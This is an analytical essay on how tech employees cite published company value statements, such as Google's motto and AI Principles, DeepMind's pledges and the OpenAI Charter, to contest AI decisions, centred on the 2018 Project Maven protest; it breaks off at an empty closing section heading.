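# How employees use published company values to contest AI decisions

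## The value statements and what they promised

Many technology companies publish texts about what they stand for and what they refuse to do. Since 2018, employees at Google, OpenAI and other companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have quoted these texts to their managers to oppose decisions such as the analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon, a censored search engine for China and OpenAI's plan to restructure. They complain that management has broken its word, whether or not it has broken the law. So the exact words matter, and people on both sides often misremember them.

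A value statement is any text in which a company publicly says what it stands for or will not do. The main disputes involve several kinds of text. A motto is a short maxim with no conditions. A prohibition clause names something the company will not do. A balancing test is a sentence that allows an action if its expected benefits outweigh its risks, with the company as judge. A statement of purpose describes what an organisation exists to do. A personal pledge is a promise that people make in their own names, and it still applies if they change employers.

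### "Don't be evil"

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, presented the motto "Don't be evil" to the public in 2004, in a letter to future shareholders that Fortune (2014) called "a remarkably prescient distillation of Google's essence". The letter was part of the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, the motto is both a heading and the first sentence under it. The founders wrote that shareholders would do better in the long run with "a company that does good things for the world", even if it gave up some short-term gains. Their examples all came from search: Google took no payment for placing a site in its results, and it labelled its advertisements. The passage contains nothing about weapons or governments.

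The investors to whom Google's founders addressed the motto also had little power to hold the company to it. The same letter described a share structure that would give Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors together 61.4%. The founders warned that new investors would "have little ability to influence its strategic decisions through their voting rights".

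The motto reached employees through the code of conduct. In an early version, Google called "Don't be evil" its "informal corporate motto", described the code as "an intentionally expansive statement of principles", and said its most important audience was "within our own walls". The code was much broader than the founders' paragraph about search results. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* likewise broadened the motto into a "moral compass" for hard choices. Popik's *“Don’t be evil” (Google motto)* reproduces the code as of 11 April 2012. By then, it closed with a line that protesters would later quote, which begins "And remember… don't be evil" and ends "if you see something that you think isn't right – speak up!" After an update dated 5 April 2018, the motto survived only in that last line, as BetaNews noted in *Google quietly relegates 'Don't be evil' from its Code of Conduct* (2018). The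 line was still there in the version of 17 January 2024.

Legally, the code is a set of workplace rules, and it mainly binds workers rather than the company. Google requires employees and board members to follow it and can fire those who don't. It expects temps, vendors and contractors to follow it too. But in the 2024 code, Google also asks staff not to be silent if they think a colleague "or the company as a whole may be falling short of our commitment", and it prohibits retaliation against any worker who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. Workers can report to a manager, human resources, an ethics office or a helpline, or to the board's audit committee for misconduct by the most senior executives. A separate chapter restricts what staff may disclose outside the company. Google therefore invites employees who think a contract is evil to say so internally,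 but the code doesn't define evil or give anyone the job of deciding whether a contract is evil.

### The AI Principles

Google's AI Principles are longer and far more specific. Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the company published them on 7 June 2018, after months of internal dispute over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage project. Legally, they are a post on the corporate blog, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced them.

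Google introduced the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". That description makes them much harder to dismiss as decoration, and no comparable sentence accompanied the motto. In the next paragraph of the post, Google was more guarded and expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

The post then gives two lists. The first has seven objectives, each completing the phrase "we believe that AI should": benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go to uses that fit the other principles. Most of these aims set no threshold that Google could fail to meet. The first, however, includes a balancing test, under which Google will go ahead where it believes that "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed" the risks it can foresee.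 In the seventh, Google promised to consider how close a technology is to a harmful use, how unique it is, how large its effect would be, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. That last factor matters a good deal for a company that sells cloud computing to governments, because Google is less directly involved in what a customer does with a general-purpose tool.

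The second list, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", is the one that staff have quoted most. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm";
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
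- technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Only three of the four items are outright prohibitions. The first item's second sentence makes it a balancing test. Where there is a "material risk of harm", Google will proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The other three have no such exception, but each leaves room for argument. A lawyer could maintain that injury is not the "principal purpose" of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, even though it may help someone aim a missile. Google also did not name the surveillance norms it had in mind.

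The AI Principles never ruled out military work. Directly below the list, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the section that Google deleted in February 2025 as one that "prohibited military use", which is broader than anything in the 2018 text.

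The two kinds of sentence require a dissenter to prove different things. Under a prohibition clause, the dissenter only has to show that a project fits the description. A balancing test depends on what Google "believes", so the dissenter has to show that management did not hold the belief, or could not reasonably have held it, usually without seeing the information management relied on. After the 2025 deletion, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, described the principles only as a balancing test. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said in the interview that Perrigo published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), adding that the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is a fair account of the balancing tests, but it leaves out the clauses on weapons and surveillance,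 which in 2018 applied regardless of how benefits and risks compared.

### The DeepMind promises

Hassabis founded DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. When Google bought it in January 2014, the founders obtained a promise about military use. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the promise was a term of the acquisition agreement. He gives Hassabis's version of the wording: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Perrigo describes the pledge as covering "military or weapons purposes". When Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed such a contract, Hassabis defended the later change of policy and did not dispute that the contract had existed.

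On paper, this is the strongest of the promises. It prohibits all military use, while the AI Principles covered only weapons. It has no balancing test and was apparently part of a contract. But neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term had an end date, whether it remained in force after DeepMind's later reorganisation inside Google, or whether "used for" covers a defence ministry that rents the technology through Google's cloud.

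A second agreement from the same sale is just as hard to inspect. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" drafted by London barristers. Under it, a panel called the Ethics Board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built, meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Hodson relied on an anonymous source for the contract and on another for the claim that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions. The Guardian had repeatedly asked who the members were and whether they had met. It got one reply on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had convened and was "an internal board". Google was by then DeepMind's only shareholder, so DeepMind would have had to act against its own parent to enforce either agreement.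 Ordinary employees were not parties to the agreements and had only Hassabis's summary to quote.

The text that DeepMind's leaders signed four years later is entirely public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised an open letter, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), and announced it in Stockholm on 18 July. The signers agreed that nobody should ever hand over to a machine "the decision to take a human life". They called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until those laws exist, they wrote, "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", and they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

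More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the day of the announcement. Conn's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), lists Google DeepMind and Hassabis as separate signatories. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* adds Legg and Suleyman, and Turner adds Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist and has since left the company. The text works as a prohibition clause for the organisation and a personal pledge for the individuals. Google cannot release those individuals from their pledge by rewriting a web page.

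The pledge is narrow, though. Conn defined the weapons as ones that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision, and expressly excluded the human-controlled drones of the time and systems that only defend against other weapons. Analysing drone footage for human operators would not obviously breach the pledge. The word most open to dispute is "support". Turner reads it broadly, and argues that a signer whose employer sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons must explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce it openly, or quit. The pledge itself contains no duty to resign and no procedure for deciding when someone has broken it.

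### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory, published its Charter on its website in 2018. The Charter is mainly a statement of purpose. It says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI" that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This is close to a prohibition, although "avoid" is weaker than "will not".

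The most unusual commitment, which few companies have ever made, is to help a rival win. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise has a loophole, because OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, whether it is careful enough, and what its chances are. Still, OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* treated the clause as a real constraint, listing it beside the cap on shareholder returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

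The Charter's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" also sounds more legal than it is. A fiduciary duty is a duty to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee owes to a beneficiary, and the beneficiary can normally enforce it in court. Humanity cannot go to court, and the Charter names nobody to act on its behalf. The Charter is also separate from OpenAI's charitable purpose, the nonprofit's legally binding aim, which state attorneys general can enforce. A third text is the short mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings, which OpenAI has reworded several times, as Willison showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). The three overlap in wording, so a quotation from one is easy to mistake for a quotation from another.

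### Whom the texts bind, and who can complain

| Text | Form | Kind | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil", founders' letter, 2004 | Letter in a share-offering document | Motto | The founders and Google, by their word to shareholders |
| "Don't be evil… speak up!", code of conduct, in place by 2012 | Workplace rules | Motto | Employees and board members, under threat of discipline |
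| DeepMind acquisition term, 2014 | Unpublished contract, by Hassabis's account | Prohibition clause | Google, towards the other party to the sale |
| AI Principles, objectives, 2018 | Company blog post | Aims and a balancing test | Google, as its own judge |
| AI Principles, "AI applications we will not pursue", 2018 | Company blog post | Three prohibition clauses and a balancing test | Google, as its own judge |
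| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Open letter | Personal pledge; prohibition clause for organisations | Each signer |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Company web page | Statement of purpose with a conditional promise | OpenAI, as its own judge |

A value statement can morally bind a company without giving employees a way to hold the company accountable for a breach. Lawyers call the right to bring a complaint and have it heard "standing", and the idea is also useful outside court.

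Employees who object to a decision have informal standing when management feels obliged to answer them on the value statement's terms, even though it doesn't have to. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers claimed in a 2024 letter that Google's military contracts violated its own AI rules. The workers had informal standing to the extent that managers felt they had to argue that the contracts complied.

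Procedural standing exists when a company body or process must apply the value statement before a decision is final. For example, it would exist if a committee had to check every defence contract against the AI Principles before anyone could sign.

A value statement has legal standing if a court, tribunal or regulator will hear a complaint that the company broke it. For example, a labour tribunal might agree to hear an engineer's claim that Google fired them for speaking up, in breach of its code's ban on retaliation.

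## How quoting an employer's own words works as an argument

An employee who quotes a value statement against a decision starts from words that management has already endorsed. The employee then shows that the decision conflicts with those words, for example because a contract is for a weapon and the company promised not to build weapons. They speak as a loyal member who wants the company to keep its word, not as an outsider who would be happy to see it fail. They also make the conflict known, first to colleagues and perhaps later to the press, so that management can't just ignore the complaint.

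This proves less than it seems to. It shows that the company's words and conduct don't fit together, but not that the conduct is wrong, and management can restore the fit from either end. It has four ways to respond:

- It can change the decision, which is what the employee wants.
- It can reinterpret the text and deny that the decision falls under it.
- It can change the text, so that the next such decision breaks no promise.
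- It can punish the speaker, which leaves the contradiction in place but makes colleagues less willing to point it out.

A manager who reinterprets a published value has still accepted that it applies and that the employee deserves an answer, which gives the employee informal standing even if the contract goes ahead. Employees can't demand an answer on these grounds from a company that never published a promise, however bad its contracts are.

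In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the same tactic in campaigns against governments. They called it accountability politics, in which activists expose the gap between a principle that a government has publicly endorsed and what it does in practice. One of their examples is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union accepted its human rights provisions, and dissidents in Moscow then quoted them back at the authorities. Employees are worse placed than the dissidents in one respect, because a company can quickly edit its own web page, while none of the thirty-five states that signed the Final Act could rewrite it alone.

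Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), explain how such an argument might move a manager it has not persuaded. In what they call rhetorical coercion, a speaker frames a demand so that the opponent has no reply the watching public would accept, and the opponent gives in regardless of their private views. Their main case is the Druze minority in Israel, who claimed equal treatment on the basis of their military service, an argument Israeli leaders found hard to reject. On this account, what matters most is how many acceptable replies management has left and who is watching. An answer that satisfies a dozen engineers in a chat group may not satisfy reporters or future recruits.

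### What the quotation adds to a moral objection

Employees who disagree about military work can still read their company's published statement about weapons and ask whether a military contract fits it. This gives a pacifist an argument that a supporter of the armed forces can also accept. If an engineer says only that the contract is wrong, many colleagues will disagree. In a 2020 survey of 160 AI professionals, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found nearly 40% neutral about working on Pentagon projects and another 38% positive. A pacifist's reasons won't persuade most of those people.

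Arguing from that common ground also limits what employees can object to. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues cite research in which ethics principles narrowed criticism to whatever the principles covered and made broader concerns look illegitimate. An engineer who argues that a piece of software counts as a weapon under the company's principles has more or less conceded, for that argument, that the company may sell anything that isn't one.

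The quotation also accuses the employer of hypocrisy, and people punish hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy by association*, Effron, Lucas and O'Connor ran four experiments on how people judge employees' wrongdoing. Participants condemned the same act more harshly when it went against an ethical value that the employer promoted, because it made the employee look like a hypocrite and not simply because it seemed more harmful. In the last experiment, participants were less likely to choose a job candidate whose misconduct contradicted a value promoted by an organisation where he had interned.

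This may help explain why staff take a company's broken promise personally, since outsiders hold employees to the company's values too. It is weaker evidence that the company is harmed by breaking the promise. The experiments tested judgements of individuals, and the hiring result is about an employer turning down a candidate, whereas a technology company worries about candidates turning it down.

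Quoting the company also gives the speaker some protection against accusations of disloyalty. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) used the term "tempered radicals" for people who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may conflict with its dominant culture. These people have to stay legitimate inside the organisation while pressing it to change. Quoting a value statement lets them do both, because the company has already endorsed the cause. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archives and their own reflections, which are good evidence of what tempered radicals do but can't show how often it protects them.

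### What studies of workplaces have found

The closest study of employees holding a leader to company values is Amy Edmondson and Sandra Cha's research at an advertising agency they called Maverick. They interviewed staff and published a short account, *When Company Values Backfire* (2002), and then a full paper, *When Values Backfire* (2006). According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, some employees took the agency's talk of diversity, teamwork and camaraderie to mean that it had no hierarchy. Then four long-serving colleagues became shareholders. One resentful worker said the chief executive had founded a company where "everyone's on the same level". Management said it had never set the agency up that way. Edmondson and Cha also found that staff attributed the chief executive's decision to expand the business to greed.

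At Maverick, staff seldom took the last step of the argument, which was to put it to the person in charge. They were convinced that their leader was a hypocrite, but he was unaware of their complaints and was the only person who could have answered them. The study covers a single agency, and the grievances were about rank, ownership and growth, not harm to outsiders. It can't show how common the pattern is, or what the chief executive would have done if someone had quoted the values to him.

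Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied workers who went public. They used news archives and tips to catalogue more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of those 25 opposed particular corporate contracts. In their model, a worker reports a harm and management asks whether the company has a framework for handling it. Workers can cite a value statement at that point, though management usually controls the answer. Workers turn to collective action when other means of influence have failed.

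Nedzhvetskaya and Tan sort workers' arguments for having a say into three types: the system harms the workers themselves, they made the product and want control over its use, or they know the system better than anyone else. None of these types covers a broken company promise, so the catalogue can't show how often protesters quoted their employer, let alone whether quoting helped. It also contains only what the press reported, mostly in English, so it would probably miss a case where a manager read a complaint, agreed and quietly dropped a project. In the full archive, 58% of the actions took place at seven American companies.

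A rival explanation for the successes is that management gave way because it needed the staff. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and attributed their success to a shared culture and to bargaining power, meaning the ability to make the other side worse off if it doesn't agree. AI specialists were scarce, and newcomers could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. The paper opens with Hassabis advising researchers to "vote with their feet".

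One of Belfield's cases shows that pressure can produce a public commitment without anyone quoting the institution's own words. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a centre it ran with an arms company, and the institute soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

If Belfield is right, employees who quote a principle may be doing little more than politely threatening to leave. His cases can't settle this, because he chose them as illustrations and the employees at the centre of them had both a shared culture and scarce skills. Separating the two explanations would require comparing workers with equally scarce skills at companies with and without a relevant promise, which none of these studies does.

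The argument looks weaker outside the famous laboratories. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. Another had tried to get senior managers to fix or halt a job-matching application that didn't vet employers properly, and recalled "quoting, you know, our organization's code of ethics". The same interviewee described being blacklisted after raising an ethics concern. A director said that the aid sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was "pretty much over".

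Another interviewee, who was worried about surveillance, steered a project away from identifying faces without appealing to any principle. They told managers that the team was too understaffed to do it. A policy at a third company gave employees more protection than either argument. Under it, nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use, so employees could stay out without having to persuade anyone, although the policy didn't stop the projects.

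Widder and colleagues say that Belfield treats AI workers as if they all had the concerns and power of the most privileged among them. None of the AI workers they interviewed described themselves as organised. But their respondents were volunteers who already had concerns, so the study can't measure how common any tactic is or how often it succeeds, and one person quoting a code of ethics is only anecdotal evidence.

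More recent evidence suggests that dissenters may struggle to find allies. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) summarises an analysis of a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that watches citizens. One software founder told IT Brew that developers now fear they won't find another job if they lose the one they have. If so, the bargaining power that Belfield described has shrunk. The feature was hypothetical, though, so the survey doesn't show what these developers would do if a colleague pointed out that their employer had promised never to build it.

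### One contract under three texts

Suppose a company agrees to adapt its image-recognition software for a defence ministry. The software will mark vehicles and people in drone video, analysts will check the marks, and the ministry will use some of the results to choose targets for air strikes. This hypothetical case resembles Google's work on Project Maven.

An engineer who quotes the motto "Don't be evil" can raise almost any objection, such as that air strikes kill bystanders, that the software will make mistakes, that the war is unjust, or that management hid the contract from staff. Management can answer every objection by appealing to the same motto, arguing for example that better analysis may spare bystanders or that it might be worse to leave soldiers with poorer tools. No document could settle who is right, so the two sides still have the moral disagreement that the quotation was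 supposed to avoid. But the engineer has forced a manager to tell the staff that helping to choose targets for air strikes isn't evil, which some managers would rather not say.

If the engineer relies on the weapons clause in Google's 2018 AI Principles, objections that the war is unjust or the contract is secret no longer apply, because the clause addresses neither. The remaining questions are whether marking the video directly facilitates the strikes and whether that is the software's main purpose. The statement of work, the list of users, and the design of the system that receives the marks can help answer them.

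Management can reply that the software only labels objects, that a person makes every decision, and that most of the footage is for reconnaissance. These replies are decent, but they depend on facts that can change. If a later version of the contract sends the labels straight to a targeting system, the engineer can quote both the clause and management's earlier defence of the contract. Management has a motive to delete a clause that leaves it so few replies, and Google deleted this one in 2025.

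Google's balancing test requires that benefits substantially outweigh risks, so the dispute becomes one about estimates. Suppose management expects the software to save 30 lives a year and to cause 5 deaths through mistaken identification. An engineer who proves that it will cause 10 deaths has still not shown a breach, because management can answer that 30 is substantially more than 10. Proving that the danger is real is not enough either, because the test applies only where there is already a material risk.

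The engineer does better to ask how management reached its belief, including whether anyone wrote the estimate down before the company signed and whether it counted people on the ground or only the ministry's own troops. The test also ends with a promise, quoted by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, that Google "will incorporate appropriate safety constraints", and the engineer can ask to see those constraints. Management can reply that the analysis is classified or commercially sensitive, and because the text makes the company its own judge, the engineer cannot use it to challenge that reply. An engineer can therefore fairly use a balancing test to demand reasons, but it offers little support for demanding that the company stop.

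### Whether every side can claim a vague value

The main objection to quoting company values is that they are so vague that anyone can claim them. Employees at Maverick read a commitment to teamwork as a ban on hierarchy. Adam Smith, Esq., a site about the business of law firms, concluded that staff may see any negative performance review as a breach of "a sense of community", and added that a firm's core values can conflict. Managers can quote values too. Albu, who studied a cooperative, found that values fostered identification and collective action when managers invoked them in daily work. Judging by the CSET survey, some colleagues will also support a military contract and quote "benefit society" in its favour.

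One way to test the objection is to ask whether management could quote the same sentence as a reason to sign the contract. Management could cite "Don't be evil" in favour of the deal by arguing that abandoning soldiers is evil. It could also cite a balancing test, since a company that believes the benefits are large enough has met its own condition for going ahead. But it can't cite a promise not to build weapons as a reason to take on drone work. It can only argue that the promise doesn't cover that work. The objection is therefore right about mottos, aims and balancing tests, but mostly wrong about prohibition clauses, where the dispute is over what the clause covers and the company is embarrassed even by work that falls just outside it.

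Even a vague value doesn't support every reading equally well. In Krebs and Jackson's account, the audience decides which readings are acceptable, and an audience that would accept "we are protecting soldiers" as a reading of "Don't be evil" might laugh at "we need the revenue". Vague wording also didn't calm the staff at Maverick, who grew angry over promises that management didn't think it had made. A vague phrase may bring in more supporters than a precise one, because each can read their own complaint into it. But when they confront management, it can say, sometimes truthfully, that it never meant any such thing.

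## From a motto to written rules: Project Maven

Google's AI Principles didn't exist when its staff began to object to Project Maven in early 2018. Staff could point to the motto, the code of conduct's instruction to speak up, and the company's habit of avoiding defence work. After Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, for example, it said it would honour the firm's military contracts but seek no new ones.

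### A quiet contract

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. C4ISRNET (2018), a defence trade publication, reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, expected software to let analysts review two or three times as much footage in the same time. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Google's cloud division won part of the work in September 2017, as a subcontractor to a Virginia company, ECS Federal. In emails from that month, made public in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), executives worried about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the division's head scientist, called the subject "red meat to the media". A member of the sales team noted that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, but predicted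 the news would get out anyway. Nobody in the published passages asked whether the contract fit the company's values.

A few senior engineers objected to Project Maven early. Most staff learned of it in late February 2018, after a colleague wrote about it on Google's internal social network, and Gizmodo reported on it in March. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes a company-wide meeting that month at which an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Brin replied that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice.

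His answer fits how Paul Buchheit, the engineer credited with coining "Don't be evil", explained the motto to Kowitt. When she asked how Google decided whether a project met the standard, he said that "any arbitrary employee was empowered to ask". On that understanding, the motto gave employees the right to have their questions heard, without guaranteeing a decision on them.

### The letter

Staff then wrote to Pichai. The New York Times reported the letter on 4 April, and IT-Online (2018) reprinted it. The letter opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war."

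The signers mentioned the motto once, to answer managers who might defend Maven by saying that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They replied that Google was different because of its history, its promise not to be evil and the billions of people whose lives its products touched. They used the motto to hold Google to a higher standard than competitors that had made no such promise, not to argue that Maven was evil.

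The signers also quoted another of Google's stated values, that every user is trusting the company and that staff must never jeopardise that trust. They cited it to show that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. The value applies only loosely, since it concerns Google's users and Maven was about people filmed by drones. The signers concluded that the contract stood "in direct opposition to our core values", but they didn't spell out which value it broke or how.

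The signers devoted about as much of the letter to Google's self-interest. They warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", and that the public, already nervous about biased and weaponised AI, would come to see Google as another Raytheon or Palantir. Even a manager who thought the motto was only a slogan would have had to consider these risks.

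They also responded to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, who had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They wrote that her assurance ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", because once the military had the technology, it could easily use the technology to help with both.

The letter demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. That policy would have been much broader than the prohibition clause staff eventually got.

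About 3,100 people had signed by early April, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). By mid-May the total was almost 4,000. Bergen reported for Bloomberg that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty had signed. Signatures passed 4,600 by the start of June and eventually came close to 5,000.

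### "Non-offensive" work

Google replied in April that its part of Maven was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes". It said its work used only unclassified data and open-source software that any cloud customer could get. It also said the software flagged images for people to review and was intended to save lives. Google was denying that Maven counted as warfare technology, rather than defending the building of such technology.

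The denial was only partly convincing. The software did use TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, and Gizmodo (2018) noted that the Pentagon could have kept using it without Google's help. But Google was also helping to develop the product. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use it. Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases".

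Managers made other arguments too. Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, and gave Bergen the example of spotting landmines. Staff also heard that if Google refused, a less scrupulous rival would do the work. One employee called this argument "terrible".

Google made its first real concession at a town hall in the second week of April. Citing Defense One's sources, Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* that Greene said Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She reportedly also apologized that it had signed the contract without them. That apology amounts to an admission that the motto had given the people who signed the contract too little guidance. Greene later wrote that Google had seen the need for principles when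 it first considered the contract, which would mean it signed despite knowing it needed them.

Management held further sessions, with speakers for and against the project. The protest organisers handed out stickers, counted the people who quit and made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly company meeting. More than 700 employees joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors.

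By mid-May the promised principles had still not appeared, and about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Gizmodo, which spoke to several of them. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) reported at least 13 resignations by 1 June. Kelleher wrote of "dozens", which is higher than either count.

Some of those who left objected to any military work, or thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One told Gizmodo, "if I can't recommend people join here, then why am I still here?" Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, also quit. She called the project "such a betrayal" by a company that had presented itself as a happy organiser of information.

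### The contract ends and the principles appear

On 31 May The Intercept published the leaked emails. The sales team had expected $15 million for Google over the first 18 months, and had described Maven as "directly related" to a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. One email also said, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as a forecast of Google's revenue, though it could also mean the whole programme's budget. Greene's $9 million looked like an understatement on either reading.

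The next morning, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, as relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She is not reported to have conceded that the contract was wrong or broke a promise.

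Google published the AI Principles six days later. It had probably settled on the weapons clause before Greene's announcement, because it had already told The New York Times that week that the principles under development "precluded the use of A.I. in weaponry". Reuters reported that nine people were working on the guidelines. Neither Greene nor Pichai credited the petition. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, posted the same day as the principles, Greene (2018) credited the company's leading AI researchers with helping to guide them. Pichai later said that he too had listened to people who actually build AI, and added, "We don't run the company by referendum."

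### How much the motto contributed

The best evidence that the motto mattered is that the revolt happened at Google. Amazon also had some Maven work, according to the leaked emails, but its staff mounted no comparable protest. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, circulated a petition that also asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse the work, but it had only about 300 signatures by July. Terry Winograd, who had been Page's academic adviser, told Kowitt that Google had consciously cultivated its image and that this made it "much more prone to this kind of uprising". Laura Nolan's sense of betrayal fits his explanation, since it implies that she had expected better of Google.

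But Google also differed from Amazon in having weekly meetings where anyone could question the founders, tens of thousands of internal discussion groups, and a record of dropping the defence contracts of companies it bought. The comparison shows that Google's culture mattered, but the motto was only one part of that culture.

The motto also helped the protest spread outside the company. In May, academics wrote in an open letter that Google had a responsibility to benefit society and that its motto "famously embraces this responsibility" (reproduced in Casilli, 2018, *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*). Reporters also cited the motto, sometimes inaccurately. Bergen called it "do no evil" and Reuters wrote of a "stated principle of doing no harm", but readers still understood the charge of hypocrisy.

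The motto can't explain the timing, because it was in the code of conduct when Google signed the contract and stayed there throughout the spring, while management defended the deal. Something else must have changed by 1 June.

Google seems unlikely to have reversed itself overnight, although Greene made her announcement the morning after the leaked emails appeared. Pichai had told a staff meeting the week before that the guidelines would be out "very, very soon", so Google was already preparing to set limits. The leak may have hurried the announcement, but months of hostile coverage probably mattered more than any one story, and Greene herself cited the backlash as a whole.

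Fear of losing staff is the more persuasive explanation. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped "to head off a rebellion by employees". A dozen resignations did little damage to a company of that size, but some of the discontented employees would have been hard to replace. Members of the AI team told colleagues that Maven would hurt recruiting, and a few employees went on "interview strikes", refusing to help hire anyone. By 1 June more than 700 academics had signed the outside letter (The Intercept, 2018), and Google recruited from their field. Pichai's remark about listening to the people who build AI also supports this explanation, although it suited him to suggest that he had taken experts' advice rather than given in to a petition.

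All this supports Belfield's view that bargaining power won the campaigns of those years, as does Laura Nolan's later assessment. She told Beatrice Nolan, for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had responded to Maven by closing many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise.

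The motto therefore better explains why so many people at Google felt entitled to object than why management gave in. It did give employees informal standing. Executives spent three months answering them in town halls, and argued that the work was harmless when they could have said it was none of the staff's business. But the executives used those answers to defend the contract, and Google dropped it once defending it had become too damaging.

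### What staff won

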